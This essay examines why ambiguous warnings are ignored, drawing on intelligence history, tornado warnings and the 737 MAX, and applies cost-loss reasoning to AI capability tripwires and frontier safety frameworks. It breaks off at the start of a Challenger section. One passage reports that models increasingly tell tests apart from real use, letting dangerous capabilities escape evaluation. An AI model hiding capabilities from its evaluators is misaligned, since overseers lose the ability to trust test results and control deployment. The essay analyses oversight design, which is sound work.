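# Why ambiguous warnings go unacted upon, and how AI tripwires could be built to act on them

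## Warnings, tripwires and the steps between a signal and a response

A warning is a judgment that harm may be coming, given to someone who can act on it. Most warnings are ambiguous because the evidence also has a plausible harmless explanation. Troops gathering near a border may be preparing to invade, or they may be on exercise. Inquiries into surprise attacks and disasters often find that people noticed evidence of this sort, discussed it and set it aside.

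One proposed remedy is to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which response, so that people don't have to settle whether to act while the danger is growing. Writers on advanced AI call this a tripwire. Since 2023, AI developers have published policies based on this idea, mostly about abilities that future models might have, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. These policies are only a few years old, while the record of ignored warnings in war and engineering is much longer, so most of the evidence on what makes people act on warnings comes from outside AI.

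### Signal and noise

The basic vocabulary of signals and noise comes from *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, a 1962 book by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter about how Japan surprised US forces in December 1941. A signal is evidence that bears on the danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Signals are hard to pick out because they arrive mixed with noise and look like it.

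People who judge such evidence can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning given when there is no danger. A miss is a danger that gets no warning or no response, which includes cases where an organisation's analysts see the danger but its leaders do nothing.

Cynthia Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980. Her textbook on producing warnings, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), describes a warning as a hypothesis that can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". She allows exceptions, since by August 1939 any newspaper reader could see war coming, but she treats such clarity as rare. She also distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or might take before attacking, and analysts list these steps in advance. An indication is information that suggests what the adversary is about to do, for instance by showing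 that a listed step is under way. It can be a photograph, a call-up of reservists or even the absence of something. An indicator list specifies what to look for, but not what anyone must do on seeing it.

### From observation to action

Several steps separate noticing from acting. The defence researcher Regan Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, sets out a chain that the strategist Thomas Mahnken identified:

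1. An adversary does something, and the intelligence services either observe it or miss it.
2. Analysts interpret what the services observed, correctly or not.
3. The analysts present their interpretation to decision-makers, who choose to act or choose not to.
4. Decision-makers who choose to act take the right action, the wrong one or, in the end, none.

A warning has to get through all four steps. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 41 percent of the time. Collecting better evidence doesn't improve the later steps. Copple cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who argue that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise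 it because they were pursuing other policies. Grabo describes a meeting where someone pointed out that analysts using indicator lists had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". Grabo had spent her career on that method and is not a neutral judge of its record. But the newcomer had a point, since Grabo herself held that a warning does not exist until a policymaker has received it and knows they have been warned.

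The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows how differently governments can treat the same warning. Military planners sort warnings roughly by how far off the attack is. Strategic warning concerns an adversary's high-level preparations for war, operational or "ambiguous" warning concerns its military preparations as they become clearer, and tactical or "unambiguous" warning comes in the final days. According to Copple, all three kinds preceded the invasion. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead, while Russia was stating openly that it wanted Ukrainian territory. Forces then moved in mass from Russia's central and western military districts towards the border. Field hospitals followed on February 19, five days before the attack.

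Washington and London believed the warning, but the invasion surprised Germany and France, which in Copple's account refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a Taipei Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 100 intelligence, military, diplomatic and political insiders, places much of the disbelief inside the European intelligence services. If that is right, the failure in Europe came at the interpretation step, before any politician had to choose. The CIA and MI6 foresaw the invasion but wrongly assumed that Russia would quickly take over Ukraine.

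*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes grading warnings on three scales, which suits a case like this better than the labels "success" and "failure". The analytical scale measures whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process scale measures whether the warning passed through the organisation to the people who needed it, and the political scale measures how receptive those people were. Ikani applies the scales to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, using 23 public records in all. Performance within a single case often differed considerably between scales, and doing well on one could come at the expense of another.

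Ikani offers the cases as illustrations, not comparisons, so they cannot show which kind of weakness is most common. The scheme is still useful for deciding what to fix, since an organisation that scores badly on receptivity will gain little from more sensors or cleverer analysts. The scheme can also account for warnings that reduced the damage without averting the crisis, which a simple verdict of success or failure would misclassify.

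### Why "unambiguous warning" is a poor condition for action

Decision-makers who worry about false alarms can wait for clear evidence, but they may not agree on what counts as clear. Copple describes a planning session of US military officers around 2022, where one officer suggested that the plan define "unambiguous warning" for future readers. Everyone agreed, but when each officer described what he or she would count as a clear and unmistakable sign of coming war, the others disputed every definition. After more than 90 minutes, the argument had become acrimonious and the group was no closer to a shared definition. If anything, the officers had become more set in their separate views.

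This is one participant's account of one meeting, but the problem is general. Intelligence services attach high, moderate or low confidence to their assessments, and planners associate high confidence with unambiguous warning. Readers of the assessments often do not understand the difference between moderate and high confidence. A rule to "act on unambiguous warning" therefore leaves officials to argue, in the middle of a crisis, about whether the warning is unambiguous.

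Waiting for clearer evidence leaves less time to act. A government that had waited for the Russian field hospitals would have had five days. The evidence may not become clearer, either. Grabo observes that indications may decrease in the last days or weeks before a surprise attack, because the attacker has finished most of the visible preparations. Analysts who report only new indications can then make a constant or growing threat seem to be easing. An adversary can also create doubt deliberately.

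Copple concludes that planners should base their plans on ambiguous warning, much the same lesson Wohlstetter had drawn from Pearl Harbor decades earlier. The argument seems right but incomplete. Anyone who acts on ambiguous evidence will sometimes respond to a threat that doesn't exist, and Copple does not work out the consequences of those false alarms.

### AI tripwires and frontier safety frameworks

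A tripwire pairs a trigger, which is an observable condition written down in advance, with a response that must follow once the condition is met. It is meant to get people to argue about how to interpret a signal and how to act on it earlier, when those arguments are easier to have.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "tripwire" early on, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described diagnostic tests that would run on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and a mechanism that would automatically shut the system down if the tests detected dangerous activity.

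The version that companies took up relies more on people. In a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, in September 2024, Holden Karnofsky described what he calls if-then commitments. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises to have particular safeguards ready for any model that has it, even if that means holding back the model's release or further development. His example is a model whose advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them may be able to remove its safety training. A developer that cannot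 meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Tripwire commitments are attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect the dangerous capability next year can sign alongside people who think it will never arrive, since the skeptics expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

Developers look for dangerous capabilities with evaluations, but the results can be ambiguous because most evaluations set tasks much easier than the real thing, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests leaving a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest that the capability is near. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone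 could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as building the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the real-world capability, but there would be no practical way to find out, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. The planners in Copple's story never managed to write a rule like this for acting on uncertain evidence.

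Karnofsky uses "tripwire" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean only the capability, and lists six candidates. They include helping a state program build far more damaging biological weapons, greatly speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research itself. Among other criteria, a tripwire capability should carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Karnofsky helped develop the if-then idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it, so he writes as an advocate, but he acknowledges that the companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they arrived at them.

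AI developers make these commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) still counts twelve in September 2026. According to METR's online list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework as of late 2025.

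A developer can have a framework without having a tripwire. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Comparing METR's lists by name shows that only six developers had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Several companies have revised their frameworks since, so the tally may have shifted. The frameworks also differ in how often developers must test, how large a buffer they leave and what the final response is; some provide for deleting a model's weights and others only for a pause, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

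The documents now have some legal force. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office, and a California law requires large developers to publish theirs, as Zhu reports. In July 2026 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the fuller frameworks of five leading companies still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and "clear decision authority".

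Bostrom's tripwire would have fired automatically, but a frontier safety framework depends on a chain of steps like Mahnken's. An evaluation has to detect the capability, staff have to interpret the score, someone has to take the result to the executives, and the executives have to hold back a product. Each step can fail in an AI company much as it can in a defence ministry.

### Missing cases and hindsight

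The case studies used to explain ignored warnings are a biased sample, because people chose them for their bad outcomes. Government inquiries after attacks and accidents can establish that signs of danger came before the disaster, but not how often similar signs came before nothing. A person deciding whether to act needs to know that frequency. Egypt massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises every year from the late 1960s, but attacked only in 1973. Warnings that worked can also drop out of the record, since a deterred attack leaves little to investigate. Ikani finds that scholars of warning still concentrate on isolated failures. Copple writes that there have been dozens of surprises for every Ukraine, which may be true, but the article contains no count.

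Hindsight distorts even the cases that do get studied. Wohlstetter remarked that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", while beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this idea in experiments, and he names Wohlstetter's book as a strong influence in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his work on the subject. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports three experiments, all with students at Israeli universities.

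The first experiment used four descriptions of about 150 words each. One was about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another was about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two were clinical cases from psychotherapy. Each came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the description. Four other groups read the same text plus a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the description.

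In all 24 comparisons, students who believed that an outcome had happened rated it as more probable than students who knew no outcome did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. English-speaking students who knew no outcome gave a British victory over the Gurkas a probability of 33.8 percent, while those who thought it had occurred gave it 57.2 percent. The odds therefore rose from about 0.51 to about 1.34, a factor of 2.6. Across all 24 outcomes, the odds roughly doubled, with an average factor of 1.96.

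The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact was to the outcome. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkas had won and 4.28 for those who knew no outcome. The same fact looked more like a signal or more like noise depending on which outcome the reader believed had happened.

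In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, an error not significantly smaller than when people made no effort to ignore the outcome. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. Members of an inquiry face a task similar to the one in the third experiment, since they have to reconstruct what officials could have seen at the time.

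Later replications have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an average difference of only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. The register lists a 2024 study by Pinto as another failure, but it may well describe the same sample as Seda's, since both studies have the same unusual extension to depressive symptoms and report their results in nearly the same words.

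The size of the effect in short written vignettes is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for hindsight bias goes beyond vignettes. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), covers studies that found it in many experimental and real-world settings, including clinical diagnosis, legal judgments and safety engineering. The review also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might do some good. For a reader of an inquiry report, a dated memo, a radar log or a record of who telephoned whom is more useful for that purpose than an investigator's later opinion that the signs were plain.

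## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Whether an ambiguous warning is worth acting on depends on what the response costs and how much harm it could prevent. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for comparing the two, dating back at least to the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström's work in 1922.

### The cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, illustrate the rule with Aesop's fable. They assume that answering the shepherd boy's alarm costs the villagers $60 in lost work (six villagers for an hour at $10 each), and that ignoring it when there is a wolf costs them $600 in sheep (three at $200 each). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 percent. If he did that and his probabilities were sound, up to 90 percent of his alarms could be false without leaving the villagers worse off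 for coming, but in the fable they stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

In general terms, let *C* be the cost of responding, *L* the loss if the danger is real and nobody responds, and *p* the probability that it is real. Most responses prevent only part of the loss, so let *e* be the fraction that the response averts. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Responding has an expected cost of *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*, because the response costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and some of the loss still gets through. Responding is cheaper when

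*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

This rule can justify acting even when the danger is unlikely. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if responding does exactly half as much harm as it would prevent in a real emergency. When the response does little harm and the potential loss is large, the threshold can be very low.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model, and 1 percent of models like it have a dangerous capability that would cause a $50 billion loss. A test for the capability sets off an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. These figures and the costs below are invented.

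Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would set off the alarm. So would 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. One alarm therefore raises the probability of danger from 1 percent to 80 in 1,070, or about 7.5 percent. If a second, independent test had the same error rates, 64 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones would set off both alarms, so two alarms would raise the probability to about 39 percent.

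The developer could delay the release briefly, which costs $0.2 billion and averts half the loss. That is worth doing when *p* is above 0.2/(0.5 × 50), or 0.8 percent. The developer could instead halt the project, which costs $5 billion and averts 90 percent of the loss. The halt beats doing nothing when *p* is above about 11 percent, but the developer should also compare it with the delay. The halt costs $4.8 billion more than the delay and averts a further 40 percent of the loss, or $20 billion, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above 24 percent.

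| Evidence | Probability of danger | Expected net saving from the delay | Expected net saving from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test stays silent | 0.2% | −$0.1 billion | −$4.9 billion |
| No test yet | 1% | $0.05 billion | −$4.6 billion |
| One alarm | 7.5% | $1.7 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Two independent alarms | 39% | $9.6 billion | $12.7 billion |

One alarm is enough to justify the delay, even though more than nine in ten such alarms are false. A second alarm justifies the halt, even though the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The delay is slightly worthwhile even before any test, because the 1 percent starting probability of danger is above the 0.8 percent threshold for delaying, but it stops being worthwhile if a test raises no alarm.

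The case for the halt depends heavily on the two alarms being independent. If both tests draw on the same set of biology questions, and those questions leaked into the model's training data, a harmless model might answer them from memory and set off both alarms. If the second test always agrees with the first, its alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 7.5 percent. In a milder case, a harmless model that has set off the first alarm might have a 50 percent chance of setting off the second, instead of 10 percent. Two alarms then give a probability of about 11 percent, and the delay is again the better response. With the other figures unchanged, the halt stops being the best choice once a harmless model's chance of setting off the second alarm after the first exceeds about 20 percent.

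Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty when several reports trace back to one source. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that the volume and redundancy of information can hinder analysis in a fast-moving crisis. It helps to check whether a single mistake could have produced both alarms before treating the second as confirmation.

### Choosing the cut-off

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off score that sets off an alarm. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. Only a better test can improve one without worsening the other.

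Combining tests involves a similar choice. If the developer in the example ran both independent tests and responded when either fired, it would miss 4 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent, but its false alarm rate would almost double, to 19 percent. If it responded only when both fired, its false alarm rate would drop to 1 percent, but it would miss 36 percent of dangerous models.

The US National Weather Service seems to have raised its threshold for issuing tornado warnings around 2012. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), Brooks and Correia examined the agency's warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of before they formed rose from about a quarter to roughly 70 percent in 2011, then fell to 50 percent by 2016. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes. Average notice for the tornadoes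 warned of in advance had stayed near 18.8 minutes for 26 years, but it fell to 15.6 minutes. The proportion of warnings that proved false also fell. Brooks and Correia infer that the service had begun to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, although they found no official policy change that explained the shift.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to where to set the cut-off for acting on a warning. A footnote in Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision*, repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war. "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." He would have been right in about 96 percent of those years, but his forecasts were useless because they missed both wars.

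The false alarm rate is easily confused with the false alarm *ratio*. The rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, while the ratio is the share of alarms that are false. In the example above, the rate is 10 percent and the ratio is over 92 percent. A developer could truthfully say that its test is wrong about only one harmless model in ten, even though nearly all its alarms are false. The gap is large because dangerous models are rare, and it would persist even with a much better test.

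Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the condition that a warning system has to meet before its alarms are worth acting on. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate, *s* the share of cases that are dangerous and *r* the cost-loss ratio, then

*H*/*F* > [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*]

The ratio *H*/*F* measures how strongly an alarm indicates danger, and for the invented test it is 8. With *C*/(*eL*) as the cost-loss ratio, the delay is justified if *H*/*F* is at least 0.8, while the halt is better than doing nothing only if *H*/*F* is at least 12.4. The test is therefore strong enough to justify the delay but not the halt, so it makes little sense to ask whether a test is "reliable enough" before specifying the response.

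The rule so far minimises the average loss, which suits a farmer who makes the same decision on hundreds of frosty nights. People facing a catastrophe may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Stephenson works through a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of about 8 percent gives the lowest average total loss, while a rate of 23 percent best limits the loss in an unusually bad month. On the same assumptions, moving to the higher rate raises the hit rate from a little under half to about three quarters. The difference between the two cut-offs grows as the hazard gets rarer. So a government that could not recover from a miss has a reason to accept more false alarms than the average-loss rule allows.

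### The cry-wolf effect

The arithmetic so far assumes that people respond to the tenth alarm as they did to the first. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, each one does further harm. US tornado warnings are the best place to look for this cry-wolf effect, because about three quarters of them are false alarms and the Weather Service records every one.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from casualty data. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a local ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, so the service could not expect to save lives just by accepting more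 false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed residents within a month of a severe storm about what they did when they heard the warning, which casualty figures don't show. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, and the link was stronger for taking shelter than for looking up more information. But people had little idea what the ratio was. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from one to ten, 64.8 percent answered one or two, although most areas had a ratio above 50 percent. Their ratings didn't predict what they did, either. It's hard to see how a ratio people don't perceive could put them off, unless they react to it without noticing.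 The counties may instead differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues call for "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. After a false alarm, 57.9 percent expected to listen to future warnings more, while 38.3 percent expected to second-guess them. This is weaker evidence against the effect than the sample size suggests, because the surveys included few people with reliable warnings for comparison. The average county ratio was about 87 percent, and around 30 percent of respondents lived in counties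 where every warning had been false.

After a false alarm, some people may respond late to the next warning rather than ignore it, and that delay could kill someone if a tornado is fifteen minutes away. In the same surveys, 55 percent said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. A resident of Carnation, a town where a siren had sounded falsely many times, told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether the danger was real.

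Misses also damage trust. In a regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes made people see the warning system as less accurate. People who thought it inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted the Service less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. An agency that raises its cut-off to protect its credibility may therefore still lose some through the extra misses.

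The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) treats it as established that hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time. The tornado studies support only the weaker claim that false alarms probably reduce the response somewhat. The size of the effect is uncertain, and it may not appear everywhere.

Roulston and Smith modelled when a forecaster should issue warnings if false alarms do make people less likely to comply. Their simplest version assumes that the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts warning, so a forecaster who warns at 30 percent gets 30 percent compliance. For a response that costs almost nothing compared with the loss, this raises the best cut-off from near zero to 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. However, this version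 also assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the cut-off to account for compliance reduces the expected cost by less than 5 percent. AI developers watching for rare dangers with imperfect tests look more like this second case, so they would gain little by waiting to warn until they were sure.

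Telling people the probability may work better. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), by Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 489 students decided whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. They lost 303 points for sheltering at the first update and 1,500 for being caught unprotected. Students who saw a percentage understood the danger better, made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw the usual "watch" and "warning" labels. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which stating the uncertainty preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did. The students in the 2022 experiment were playing for points and were in Washington State, where tornadoes are rare. Still, the result makes sense, because someone told there is a 7 percent chance of a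 tornado has not been told anything false if none comes.

### Whether failures are inevitable

Decisions in war and in AI companies involve a small group of people who know one another, so a false alarm can damage the standing of the person who raised it. The political scientist Richard Betts gives an example in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. Israel's military command thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger seriously in May, and nothing happened. He complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right. Betts got this account from another scholar in a private communication, so it is an anecdote, but it shows how a false alarm could contribute to a failure to act on a later warning.

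Betts argues that failures of this kind are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about what it means, and reforms introduced after one failure lapse before the next. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The usual remedies cause problems too. Worst-case analysis makes a warning system more sensitive, but the extra false alarms make its users less responsive to warnings. Appointing a devil's advocate can turn dissent into a routine that busy leaders learn to discount. Betts held this view for decades. A Federation of American Scientists review of his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence* quotes him as writing that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures". He favoured incremental reform because he thought that improving one part of the system tends to damage another.

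Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) offers a more hopeful view. Dahl, also a political scientist, compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to prevent or defeat. Intelligence succeeded when it gave precise warning, about a particular plot or target, to leaders who were willing to listen. Broad strategic warnings rarely achieved much by themselves. Including these successes corrects some of the bias that comes from studying only disasters. But Dahl leaves open what to do when the warning is imprecise, as it usually is, and receptive leaders are easier to recognise after the event than before it.

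Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet major failures are inevitable. If dangerous and harmless situations can produce the same evidence, any cut-off for acting, short of constant alarm, will miss some dangers, and investigators will later find the signals that fell below it. But this doesn't mean that the rate of failure is fixed. A second independent test, a less disruptive response or a faster route to the decision-maker can each reduce the damage.

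Betts is probably right that no system will catch everything, and Dahl is probably right that particular attacks can be prevented. Dahl's two conditions, precise warning and receptive leaders, are a useful guide to what an AI tripwire has to supply. Evaluating a particular model for a particular capability can give a more precise warning than a general worry about AI. Fixing the response in advance is meant to make action depend less on whether leaders are receptive when the warning comes.

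### A number that did not settle the matter

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the year before. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

The FAA then estimated the risk of letting the fleet keep flying. According to Good Morning America, the analysis showed the potential for more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if MCAS was left unchanged. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

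Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in the five months between the two accidents would be about 13 percent. The actual chance was presumably lower, because the fleet was still small and the FAA had alerted pilots to the problem. An official could have used the same estimate to argue for grounding the aircraft at once, because it implied repeated crashes, or for letting it fly for a few more months, because most of the risk lay in later years, when the software would already be fixed.

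Choosing between those arguments required judgments that were not in the estimate. Someone had to decide how much the pilot alert reduced the danger, how to weigh lives against the cost of grounding hundreds of flights, and whether passengers should bear any avoidable risk from a known defect. An official who prices everything in dollars and one who believes that no airliner should fly with such a defect could agree on the probability and still reach opposite decisions. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's final report on the aircraft has a section on who knew about the analysis, which matters because people cannot act on an estimate they never see. In an earlier document quoted by Good Morning America, the committee wrote that Boeing and the FAA "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash. The committee wrote this after the second crash, so hindsight may have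 affected its judgment. But if the FAA had set and published a level of risk at which it would ground the aircraft before October 2018, the argument would have been about whether the estimate met that level.

### The evidence dilemma and the objection from uncertainty

AI policymakers face a version of this problem with worse data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

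Under the cost-loss rule, acting early risks a false alarm and waiting risks a miss. The dilemma is less stark when the response has a low *C*. If the alarm is false, *C* is high for a measure that is hard to repeal, as the United States found with its mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and low for a short delay. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers have already acted on inconclusive evidence, adding safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's biology tests are the best-known case.

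The dilemma may also be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In the invented example, a test that finds nothing lowers the probability of danger from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If dangerous models could hide well enough to cut the test's hit rate from 80 to 20 percent, the same result would lower the probability only to 0.9 percent, and the delay would still be worthwhile.

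One objection is that the 1 percent, the $50 billion and the error rates are all guesses, and a calculation can make guesses look like measurements. No one can calibrate these guesses against a record of AI catastrophes, the way a regulator can check tornado warnings against thousands of tornadoes. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes risk management for AI as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

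One reply is that people who refuse to estimate still rely on estimates. A developer that releases a model after an alarm is acting as if *p* were below *C*/(*eL*), whether or not anyone has written that down. Roulston and Smith make the same point about forecasters, who assume something about their users' costs and losses whenever they issue a warning without a probability.

A decision may also need much less precision than the objection implies. The developer in the example only has to know which side of the threshold it is on. The table below shows how low each figure could fall, with the others held fixed, before the better choice changed.

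| Invented figure | Delay after one alarm still beats doing nothing | Halt after two alarms still beats the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability (1%) | down to 0.1% | down to 0.5% |
| Loss ($50 billion) | down to $5.4 billion | down to $31 billion |
| Share averted (50% by delay, 90% by halt) | down to 5% | down to 75% |

The delay is still justified if any one of these guesses is too high by a factor of nine or ten, but the halt is not if the prior is too high by little more than a factor of two. So the objection has real force against drastic responses like the halt and much less against modest ones like the delay. Wide uncertainty about *p* is not a reason to do nothing, either. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or 14 percent, and who has to decide now, should act as if it were 7.5 percent. The uncertainty is a reason to gather more information if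 there is time, and a short delay often makes that possible.

These replies don't work for every case. If *L* is the extinction of humanity, the threshold is so close to zero that the rule would justify almost any response to almost any alarm, so it can't help anyone choose between responses. The fraction *e* may be the weakest guess of all, and no test can measure it. A halt by one developer averts little if a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later, and it could make things worse.

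The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted, because the developer pays the whole cost of a delay, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the developer in the example expected to bear only $2 billion of the $50 billion loss, its own threshold for delaying would be 20 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for society as a whole. With the probability at 7.5 percent after one alarm, the developer would do better for itself by releasing the model.

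## Keeping repeated anomalies from being accepted as normal

A threshold for acting is no use if people raise it whenever the evidence crosses it. The calculations above treated each alarm as new, but the same warning sign often comes back many times without a disaster, so the people who see it come to accept it as normal. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

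### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. The joint at the nozzle also had two rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so the original standard allowed no damage to them.

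Vaughan describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years:

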